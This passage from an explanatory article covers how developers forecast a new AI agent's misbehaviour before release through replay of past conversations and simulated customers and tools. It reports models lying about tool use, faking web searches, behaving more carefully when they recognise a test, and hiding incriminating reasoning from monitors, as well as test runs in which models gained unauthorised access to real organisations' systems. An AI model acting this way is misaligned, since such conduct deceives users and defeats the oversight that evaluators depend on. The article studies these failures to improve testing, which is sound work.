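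The 92% figure is also hard to use for a decision because it covers only changes that turned out to be large, and before release nobody knows which those will be. The published rates for disallowed content can be used to calculate how often forecasts of large changes were right. Replay forecast 12 changes of at least 1.5 times. Seven were actually that large, and replay got the direction wrong for two, which is still a good record for an early warning.

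### No better overall than the previous version's rates

OpenAI publicly registered its main hypothesis in advance, which was that replay would predict GPT-5.4's failure rates more accurately than assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The results did not support this hypothesis.

The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If *K* of *N* real responses failed and the forecast rate was *p*, the score was

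−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

with lower scores being better. Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were really better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two-thirds of the time.

This is partly because many rates barely moved, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. Of the nine categories whose rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, replay had the smaller error in three. Of the eleven that changed by more, it had the smaller error in eight. Replay therefore tends to improve on "no change" only when the versions behave differently, but a firm has to use the forecasts before it knows whether the versions differ.

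The scoring also gives the most weight to common failures. Replay's good forecast for lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its poor one for fabricated facts, and its failure on calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Because so few categories decide the result, a small mistake can change it. OpenAI originally registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Replay seemed to do better than the simple assumption with the mistyped figure, but did worse once it was corrected.

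Replay's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that began with GPT-5.1. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Replay also got the direction of change wrong. It predicted a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

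OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues report that they filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they filed the new forecasts used in the published results. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted these forecasts to the outcomes. But the new forecasts didn't exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

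The March forecasts are the fairer test of what a firm would know when it decides. They predicted no better than the previous version's rates (*p* = 0.64) and not clearly better than the Challenging Prompts estimates (*p* = 0.13). In the final analysis, replay did better than Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.047), but OpenAI corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes. The researchers warn against treating the result as confirmatory. To their credit, they published all three stages, though the final figures alone would have looked tidier.

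The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 1 in 35,000 responses, and their audit of its real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. Their only past example supporting that assumption is calculator hacking.

### Where the errors come from

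A forecast can go wrong because the replay software differs from the live service, or because people bring different conversations to the new version. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

forecast / real rate = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)]

In the last bracket, the same model answers the same users in both cases. Apart from chance, only a difference between the replay environment and the live one can make this ratio differ from 1. In the other bracket, the environment stays fixed, so its ratio measures the effect of the change in conversations. The two errors can cancel. For example, if the environment halves the measured rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will match the live rate despite both errors.

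The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live service, which they say they have since fixed.

OpenAI considers this good news, because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will do. That seems right, but the repair may not last. Nubank simulates its customers instead of replaying past conversations, and Alcobaça and colleagues report that most of the engineering effort there went into connecting the simulation to the firm's systems. They also report that many of the parts needed continual realignment afterwards. A bank that changes its tools every month would have to keep checking that its simulator still matches them.

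The bank can do part of the check before releasing anything, by replaying the incumbent on its own conversations and comparing the resulting failure rates with those already measured. If the replayed incumbent lies about tools half as often as the real one, the bank knows something is wrong with the simulator before it looks at the candidate.

Some of these errors will also affect both versions similarly, so they will partly cancel when the versions are compared. Replay estimated harassment at 37.6 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both estimates were much too low, but replay correctly showed no dramatic change. Comparing versions can still mislead in cases like calculator hacking, where replay got even the direction of the change wrong.

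Changes in the conversations were a smaller problem in OpenAI's data. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, which is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available. Users may not have caused all of that variation, because OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks. But all the releases in the study let users do broadly similar things, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model could suddenly do much more. If the bank lets its agent raise credit limits, the old conversations will contain few realistic requests for that, because customers knew the agent couldn't do it.

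### One response at a time

In a replay, the new version takes over a conversation that the current version started. If the current version asked for the customer's new address at the second turn and the new version takes over at the fourth, the address is already there. The replay therefore doesn't test whether the new version would have remembered to ask for it. The new version could respond well in the replay but still handle the same conversation badly with a real customer.

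OpenAI's rates are also per response. If each conversation had ten responses and at most one failure, a failure that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 responses could affect about 35 of every 10,000 conversations. Failures probably cluster, so fewer people would be affected. A bank or hospital cares mainly about the number of people affected, which it has to estimate separately.

### Models that recognise a test

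A simulation can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Training rewards the model for responses that satisfy a grader, so it may learn to be more careful when a prompt looks like one a grader would use.

Let *q* be the share of test conversations that the model recognises as tests. Then

measured failure rate = *q* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *q*) × (rate when it doesn't)

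A model might fail 2% of the time when it believes a conversation is real and 0.1% of the time when it believes it is a test. If it recognises 5% of test conversations as tests, the measured failure rate is 1.9%, which is close to 2%. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is 0.1%, and running more tests would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked it to classify each one as real use or a test. According to OpenAI, it classed 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones and almost 100% of conventional test transcripts. The conventional tests were recognisable by features such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from people who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

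The important result is that the first two figures are close, since real use includes some conversations that look like tests. A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. These remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of conventional alignment tests. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

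This is probably replay's clearest advantage over tests that developers write themselves, but it has two limits. First, GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this experiment. A candidate has to continue a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and the change of style might be a clue that it is being tested. Second, searching a model's reasoning works only while the reasoning shows what the model is responding to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo, which tested Astra, as saying that low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence either way because the model was more aware of being tested.

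### Replay by outsiders

A regulator or hospital that wants to check a supplier's model usually has no access to the supplier's conversations. It can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to share in exchange for free use of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models each write new final responses to 100,000 WildChat conversations.

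The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI conversations. That is a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for data two or three years out of date. Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would perform better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish a failure that affects 1 in 1,000 responses from one that affects 1 in 100,000, but they would be a weak basis for choosing between two similar versions.

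Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and some of OpenAI's graders rely on it to judge whether the model knew it was saying something false. Without the reasoning, the average error for the deception-related categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that may be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty, in which a model presents a shaky answer as certain. A doctor or an investor would particularly want to know about this failure.

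WildChat is least informative about agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all misalignment categories, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

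They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four laboratories, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour other OpenAI models. They got almost the same order with a second judge, but that was an OpenAI model too. Nobody compared the results with the other laboratories' real traffic, so the agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either predicts what users will encounter.

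OpenAI's forecasts still lack independent confirmation. One of Anthropic's system cards includes a test of destructive behaviour that uses a related technique, in which a model resamples past Claude Code sessions. But as of early October 2026, no laboratory other than OpenAI appears to have published replay forecasts alongside the rates it measured after release.

OpenAI has since moved on to harder material, simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own employees' work before it released Astra. In these simulations, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results are simulated, so the comparison can't show by itself that serious misalignment halved in real use. Coding agents also do most of their work through tools, so a forecast about them depends heavily on how realistic the simulated tool responses are.

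## How are simulated users and tools built?

Replay normally stops after one response because the customer's next recorded message is a reply to the incumbent. In the bank's example, that message might be "Thanks, I'll hold," which makes no sense after the candidate has said goodbye. To continue the conversation, the bank needs to simulate her reply.

A simulated customer is usually played by a language model, which is given a private description of the customer and writes each message in reply to whatever the candidate agent has just written. A customer following a fixed script gives the wrong answers if the agent asks its questions in an unexpected order, such as her address when it asked for her date of birth. Writing out every path in advance soon becomes impractical, because if each of four customer messages can go three ways, there are already 81 conversations (3⁴).

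### Building a simulated customer

The best-known design comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark in which a model plays each customer from a short written brief. One brief describes Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. She is in debt, sad and uses few words. The agent never sees the brief. The model playing Mei reads it along with the conversation so far, writes her next message, and produces a stop marker once she has what she wanted.

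The bank could write a brief with the same four parts:

- *Goal*: she wants a replacement for a card that never came. Once the agent offers one, she asks about a payment she doesn't recognise.
- *Hidden facts*: she moved in March. The brief gives her new address, her date of birth, and the amount and date of the payment. She answers questions about these but doesn't volunteer them all at once.
- *Persona*: she is polite, in a hurry, and inclined to accept a plausible explanation.
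- *Stopping rule*: she leaves when the agent transfers her or when she believes both matters are settled. A limit on the number of turns ends any conversation that goes round in circles.

Each part can distort the result. The persona matters most in this case, because a customer who replies "No, I've never shopped there" may lead the candidate to transfer her after all. Suppose the candidate mishandles the payment 60% of the time with customers who accept its explanation and 10% of the time with customers who object. If 40% of real customers accept the explanation but 80% of simulated customers do, the bank will measure a 50% failure rate when the true rate is 30%. The bank needs evidence about real customers to choose the right mix.

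If the agent asks for a date of birth that isn't in the brief, the model playing the customer may make one up and fail the identity check, causing a failure that isn't the agent's fault. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) tested the effect of missing facts by removing information from scenarios. The simulated user invented more when the scenario had fewer facts about the user, and the simulated tools invented more when it had fewer facts about the firm's systems.

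Commercial products use much the same design. Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior* describes scenarios with two parts, a starting prompt and a hidden "conversation plan" that covers the user's goals and how the user should react to certain questions. Google's software can generate these scenarios from the agent's own instructions and tool definitions. But the card agent's tools deal with deliveries, addresses and replacement cards, so a tester would probably have to ask for a customer with an unfamiliar payment. The bank should also generate the scenarios once and run both versions on them, because the candidate's extra sentence could otherwise produce a different set of customers. It might also raise Google's default limit of five turns, which leaves only one turn after the candidate goes wrong.

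Ada recommends that each test case focus on a single goal, which makes failures easier to diagnose but would hide this one. The candidate fails when the customer brings up the unfamiliar payment while it is still finishing the request for a new card. It might well transfer a customer who opens with the payment, and a customer who wants only a new card doesn't need a transfer.

Some support work also requires the customer to do something. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a telecoms setting in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which both the agent and the simulated user can call tools. A bank would need a simulated user with tools if its agent could not freeze a card itself and had to ask the customer to do it in her app, since the outcome would depend on whether she succeeded.

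### Deciding whether a run succeeded

In τ-bench, a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that the task's author marked as correct. It also checks that the agent's messages contained any information the customer needed. The agent can take any steps, as long as the right orders end up with the right status.

This works only if each task has one correct ending, which is why Mei's brief includes her wish to save money. If she had no preference between the return and the exchange, two different databases would both be right, and the program would fail one of them. The bank's brief needs similar care. If both a blocked card and a transfer to the fraud team are acceptable, the test must allow for both.

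Comparing end states is more forgiving than comparing each action with a reference answer. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 runs that a rule-based scorer had failed for not matching reference tool calls. The check found that half of these runs were correct.

Checking only the end state would miss an agent that read another customer's records or changed an order without asking first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass their checks even if the conversation wasn't fully satisfactory. A language model can grade what the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent explained that the old card still worked, but its verdicts need checking against people's. For the bank, it makes sense to have a program check which cards are active and a grader read the conversation.

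Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^*k*, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^8 below 25% on the retail tasks.

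The measure distinguishes between versions with the same average pass rate. Suppose one version handles every situation correctly in eight runs out of ten, while another always handles eight situations out of ten correctly and always fails the other two. Both pass 80% of runs. With *k* = 3, the first scores 47% (56/120) and the second 80%. The bank can find the two situations that the second version fails and send those customers to staff. It can't do this for the first version, which could fail in any situation.

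### From fixed answers to simulated databases

The simplest tool simulator returns the same text every time. Vapi's *Simulations advanced*, documentation for a voice-agent platform, describes this kind of simulator. For example, a tester might make the appointment tool always return a success message and a confirmation number. The fixed text can be an error message, but it can't reproduce a slow connection or a request that times out.

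Fixed answers are enough for a single lookup but fail when an action should change a later answer. Suppose the candidate blocks the old card and then checks that the block worked. If the lookup tool always lists the card as active, the candidate may block it again or tell the customer that something went wrong. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* cites this problem with fixed answers in multi-turn work as a reason to use the language-model simulator it promotes.

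A more reliable approach is to write working copies of the tools. τ-bench's tools are Python functions that read and change a small database, and *T1-Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for searches, bookings and cancellations. The same request on the same data always gives the same answer, so any difference between two runs comes from the agent or the simulated user. The drawback is that somebody has to program every rule that matters, including the one that keeps an old card active until the customer activates the new one.

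Documentation alone isn't enough to build a faithful copy of a tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real interactions, half of them successful and half failed. The researchers first restored the records to their state before each interaction, so that missing data couldn't explain an error. A simulator built only from documentation scored 53.3% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected requests. It rejected many valid but complicated requests because it applied restrictions that the real tools don't have. The bank would do better to build its copies from logs of its systems' real responses.

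A language model can also play the tools. Some developers train one for the job, as in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), which used requests and responses from more than 7,000 real interfaces. Others rely on instructions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, give a general model four things: rules for the simulation, a list of tools, the starting records and a note on what each record means. They write one step as

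(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ; *c*)

Here *s*ₜ is the current state of the simulated world, *a*ₜ is the agent's tool call, *c* is the set of four inputs and *o*ₜ₊₁ is the answer the agent receives. When the agent orders a card, the model must return a confirmation and keep its later answers consistent with that order.

In OccuBench, the state exists only in the text of the conversation, so the model has to work out from earlier messages which card is active. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* instead has a model update an explicit record after each step. Replacing that model with a weaker one raised the rate of invented tool results from 1.33% to 3.61%. People who checked 50 of the updates found 92% correct. At that rate, if errors were independent, a conversation with five linked updates would have only a 66% chance of an error-free record (0.92⁵).

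Developers can also make simulated tools fail on purpose. Hu and colleagues tested nine agents with tools that sometimes returned obvious errors or left out data without warning. The average completion rate fell from 67.5% to 62.6% with obvious errors and to 53.4% with missing data. A bank, for example, would want to know what its agent does when a lookup returns only one of a customer's two cards, with no sign that the other is missing.

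### OpenAI's test of simulated tools

Tools are especially hard to simulate for coding agents, which may make hundreds of calls in one task, each depending on files that earlier calls changed. Williams and colleagues tried it with about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. They chose runs for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 acted as the new agent and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, with four aids:

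- *The original run.* If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any failed connection. A similar call gets a plausible variation.
- *The code as it stood at the time*, in an isolated container. Commands that don't need the network can actually run there.
- *A searchable database of past tool calls and their responses* from other conversations.
- *Read-only access to network services*, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned.

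The researchers measured realism with a discriminator test. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw the start of a run followed by one real and one simulated ending in random order, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The improvement is impressive. A judge that was guessing would also score near 50%, but this one had some ability to tell the difference, since it spotted the cruder simulation most of the time. It also had another possible clue, because the two endings came from different versions of the model.

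Yet the test measures whether a simulation looks real. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says a similar test for simulated websites measures perceptual realism and plausibility, and it warns that an environment can work but behave differently from the real one. If a simulated tool reports that a card is blocked, a judge who can't see the bank's records can't tell whether the real system would have blocked it.

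The setup also favours the simulator. The same model played both simulator and judge, so the judge may overlook the kinds of mistake that the simulator makes. Williams and colleagues revised the instructions for both over eight rounds, improving each against the other, so the simulator may do worse against a different judge. The researchers also point out that the original run helps least when the new agent takes a different path. Those runs matter most to a firm testing a change, and the overall figure of 49.5% could hide poor realism in them if most runs stay close to the original.

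The experiment also compared rates of misalignment, which are a better measure of the simulation's usefulness. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past work with simulated tools, its rates of several kinds of misalignment were similar to those in the real runs. The bank could check its own simulated tools by having the incumbent repeat its past work and comparing the rates, as it can with replay. Copying the bank's systems would be harder, though, because a payment network doesn't fit in a container the way a code repository does.

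### When the simulator is wrong

Hu and colleagues ran eight agents through OccuBench's 382 professional tasks three times, each time with a different model simulating the tools. The table gives completion rates for four of the agents and the average for all eight.

| Agent | Tools by Gemini 3 Flash | Tools by Qwen 3.5 Plus | Tools by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 74.3% | 42.4% |
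| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 52.4% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 23.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Average of eight | 67.9% | 63.4% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 performed best as an agent but worst as a simulator. The choice of tasks may partly explain this last result, since the researchers had kept only tasks that an agent could solve when Gemini simulated the tools. But they also found that GPT-5.2 invented parts of the simulated world, left out people or things that should have been there, and enforced rules that weren't in the task.

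Their example of an invented world is set in an emergency department. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, has to discharge patient P-110 from Exam Room 2, move patient P-552 into that room, collect initial data and start treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. P-552 is waiting with a temperature of 39.4 °C.

When Gemini simulates the hospital's systems, the agent's query about rooms returns two, both occupied. The agent discharges P-110, moves P-552 into Room 2, runs both protocols and passes. When GPT-5.2 simulates the systems, the same query returns four rooms, two of them empty. The agent again discharges P-110 but puts P-552 in Room 3. It then starts both protocols and fails, because the task required using the room P-110 had vacated.

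Hu and colleagues blame the simulator, since Rooms 3 and 4 don't exist in the task, and say the agent's strategy was correct in all three of their examples. That seems too generous here, because the instruction named the vacated room and the agent ignored it as soon as it had a choice. A real department might well have another empty room. In the version the agent passed, Room 2 was the only free room, so the test couldn't show whether the agent would follow that part of the instruction.

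The other two examples are also ambiguous. In one, an agent must hand an urgent ticket to a database specialist, and GPT-5.2's simulated staff list omits the right person. The published record shows that the agent had asked only for staff at tier 3 or above, and the specialist was at tier 2. When Gemini was the simulator, the agent had asked for tier 2 and above. In the other example, GPT-5.2 rejects a return because the 30-day window has closed. The order's record gives that window and a delivery date in 2023, so the rejection is reasonable if the current date is in 2026. The two simulators disagreed because the task didn't specify the current date.

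A run can fail because of the agent, the simulator or the scenario, and you can't tell which from the score alone. Running the same case with a second simulator takes little effort and helps narrow down the cause. If the verdict changes, someone should read both transcripts.

Hu and colleagues are more optimistic about rankings. The same agent came out ahead with both Gemini and Qwen as the simulator in 24 of 28 pairs. The researchers say the differences in the other four were small, but their figures suggest at least one was not. Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7 by ten points with Gemini and lost by two with Qwen. Some of that swing may be chance, but a firm comparing two versions of one agent is often looking for a difference much smaller than ten points. Testing both versions with the same simulator doesn't reliably cancel out its errors.

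The researchers also warn that a language model simulates the logic of a field but makes up the data. Such a simulation can test whether an agent checks for drug interactions before prescribing, but not whether the agent handles the actual contents of a drug database. They recommend real test systems where exact numbers matter, as in financial calculations. For the bank, that means using a language model to play the customer and ordinary code to track the balances.

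### Keeping the test away from live systems

A simulated customer can still cause real transactions. If the bank runs 500 simulated conversations with its card-ordering tool connected, it may print and post 500 cards. The bank also knows least about how the candidate version behaves.

A simulation can still affect real systems after the obvious tools have been replaced. Ada's web chat and email simulations don't send a firm's webhooks, the automatic messages that one program sends another when something happens, but its voice simulations do, as on a real call. A tester who had checked everything in web chat could switch to voice and trigger a real fraud alert or change a real customer's file. Tools that connect through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to other software, also usually reach the real server. Ada has no simulated version of these tools, so the tester can only block them,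 which makes the run fail.

Other products leave similar gaps. In UiPath, the developer chooses which tools to simulate. In Vapi, test suites that the customer builds use live tools by default. Suites that Vapi generates come with simulated tools, but the company warns that these "don't cover everything" and that some requests can still reach the customer's server.

Even sophisticated developers misconfigure tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems during such tests.

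The safest arrangement is for the bank to run the candidate on a network that blocks all outside connections except to the simulators, with passwords that don't work on its real systems. If someone forgets to simulate a tool, calling it then produces an error in the transcript instead of mailing a real card. Read-only access, the fourth of OpenAI's aids, can't change a record, but it still needs caution. A simulator that looks up real accounts to make its answers realistic copies real customers' details into test transcripts, where developers and outside graders may read them.

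## Do simulated users behave like real people?

Isolating a test from live systems protects real customers, but the results are useful only if the simulated customers behave enough like real ones. In 2026, two research teams checked this on τ-bench, the benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They had people play the customer instead and compared the results.

### The same tasks with people and with models

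In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customers in 165 retail and airline tasks. Three people did each task, all with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models used to simulate users made the agent look better than it was.

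In one task, for example, a person and GPT-4o each played Daiki Johnson, a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name and postcode, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The lookup failed, so the person tried again, and wasn't sure what to say when the agent asked which order he meant. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, explained that it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

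The same pattern appears across the whole set. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. It also offered an alternative, such as trying another email address, more than twice as often as people did. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking in an airline task, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and let the agent add bags to a different trip.

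Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons into a score out of 100. Four cover the customer's behaviour: style, how they give out information, how they ask for clarification and how they react to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates, and the sixth compares how people and models rated the agent. For a behaviour that occurs at rate *M* in the model's messages and *H* in people's, the score is

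100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages are short, compared with 29% of people's, and it therefore scores about 7. The table shows some of the overall results. Its last column gives the average gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people, across five levels of task difficulty.

| Who plays the customer | Resemblance to people (out of 100) | Gap in the agent's success (points) |
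|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59.2 | 13.9 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 19.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to real people overall. More capable models do not reliably simulate customers better, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13 points above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last column matters more to a firm testing an agent, and it ranks the models differently, so a bank that picks its simulator by how human the transcripts sound may pick the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash imitated people poorly, yet the agent's success with it was almost as close to the human results as the results from two groups of people were to each other. GPT-5.1 imitated people much better, but the agent's success with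 it was twice as far from the human results.

The human results also have problems. Zhou and colleagues paid participants to play a role, and used a language model to screen out conversations in which they seemed to play it badly. A researcher who checked 51 of the model's decisions found that six of the 15 rejections among them were wrong. The benchmark's definition of success is also strict. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check. Neither problem obviously explains why simulated customers' conversations passed the same check more often, but both make the 63.6% figure an imperfect measure of how often people got what they wanted.

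### A simulator can fit some customers and not others

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks. GPT-4o ran the agent and played the simulated customer.

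The agent completed 50.0% of the tasks with simulated customers, 50.6% with white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The simulated rate was very close to the rate for white participants but more than ten points too high for Black participants. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% for white participants and 33.4% for Black participants, although the older Black group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

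The researchers also found large errors at particular levels of difficulty. Tasks that the agent never completed with simulated customers had a 30.8% success rate with Americans, and tasks that it completed 60% of the time in simulation had a 39.0% success rate. Some of this error arises because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of only five simulated runs. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing all five (0.8⁵). A second batch of simulated runs would have disagreed with the first in the same way. The sorting can't explain the gap between the two groups of Americans, because both groups drew their tasks from the same 18.

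Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. In 62.2% of the failures with human customers, the customer had caused the problem, for instance by misunderstanding something. Testing with simulated customers who rarely get confused barely measures how well an agent handles confusion. An Oxford study of people asking chatbots for medical advice found a similar weakness in simulated patients.

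The choice of simulator also affects an agent's measured success rate. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If a bank upgraded its simulated customer after testing its current agent but before testing the replacement, it could measure a nine-point improvement even if the two agents were identical.

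### Sounding like a customer and deciding like one

In both of these studies, the customer was given a goal. A person playing Daiki Johnson won't lose interest in returning the air purifier, because they were told to return it. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that such studies test only whether a simulator talks like a customer (*communicative fidelity*) and can't test whether it makes decisions like one (*decision fidelity*).

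Chen compared simulated parents with real ones, using records of 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their children. In 793 of them, the parent paid. Chen cut off 374 of the conversations at several points, and each time gave the simulator the parent's profile and the conversation so far and had it write the parent's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

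The simulated parents were too interested in buying. Among people who never paid, 25.1% of real messages were resistant, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages weighed up a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, one real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?" On average, the simulator placed non-buyers 0.40 steps too close to buying, but buyers only 0.09 steps too close.

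Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The overall average error fell from +0.24 to −0.04, but the simulator now placed non-buyers 0.10 steps too high and buyers 0.19 steps too low. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers, and that no prompt will fix it.

That conclusion seems too pessimistic, because even a perfect simulator would show this pattern. Suppose two parents have had the same conversation. One is about to say she's busy and never return, and the other is about to ask the price and pay. The simulator has only the history to work from, so the best it can do is write each reply half the time. It will then look too keen compared with the parent who left and too reluctant compared with the one who paid. The instructed simulator's errors are about what one would expect from a simulator that is right on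 average but can't predict who will pay.

The original simulator's lean towards buying is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on splitting people by what they did later. Chen also measured how this lean varied with what the agent had just done. The table gives the share of replies in which the user considered a purchase.

| What the agent had just done | Real customers | Simulated customers |
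|---|---|---|
| Asked a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Reassured the customer | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| Pushed to close the sale | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Answered an objection | 26.6% | 43.6% |
| Pitched the service | 45.3% | 75.2% |

The simulator was nearly right after a neutral question but wrong by 30 points after a pitch. Its error therefore depends on what the agent does, which matters when two versions of an agent behave differently.

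The customers are Chinese parents, who may refuse more indirectly than others. The comparison also includes only moments when the real parent replied, so it misses parents who stopped answering.

### Better prompts and better training

Rewriting a simulated customer's instructions takes little effort, but it can make the customer less realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play the customer on 50 tasks and told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it showed less emotion than before. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap between the agent's success with simulated customers and with real people grew from 18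 points to 29.

When Seshadri and colleagues limited how often the simulated customer could be polite, the match between simulated and real success rates improved for Indian, Kenyan and Black American participants and got worse for white Americans and Nigerians. Giving the simulator a name and a city from the participants' country improved the match by 7.9 points for India, worsened it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria. With only 18 tasks, some of these changes are probably noise. Still, nobody could have predicted from the prompts which groups would benefit, so a firm has to check each new prompt against real customers.

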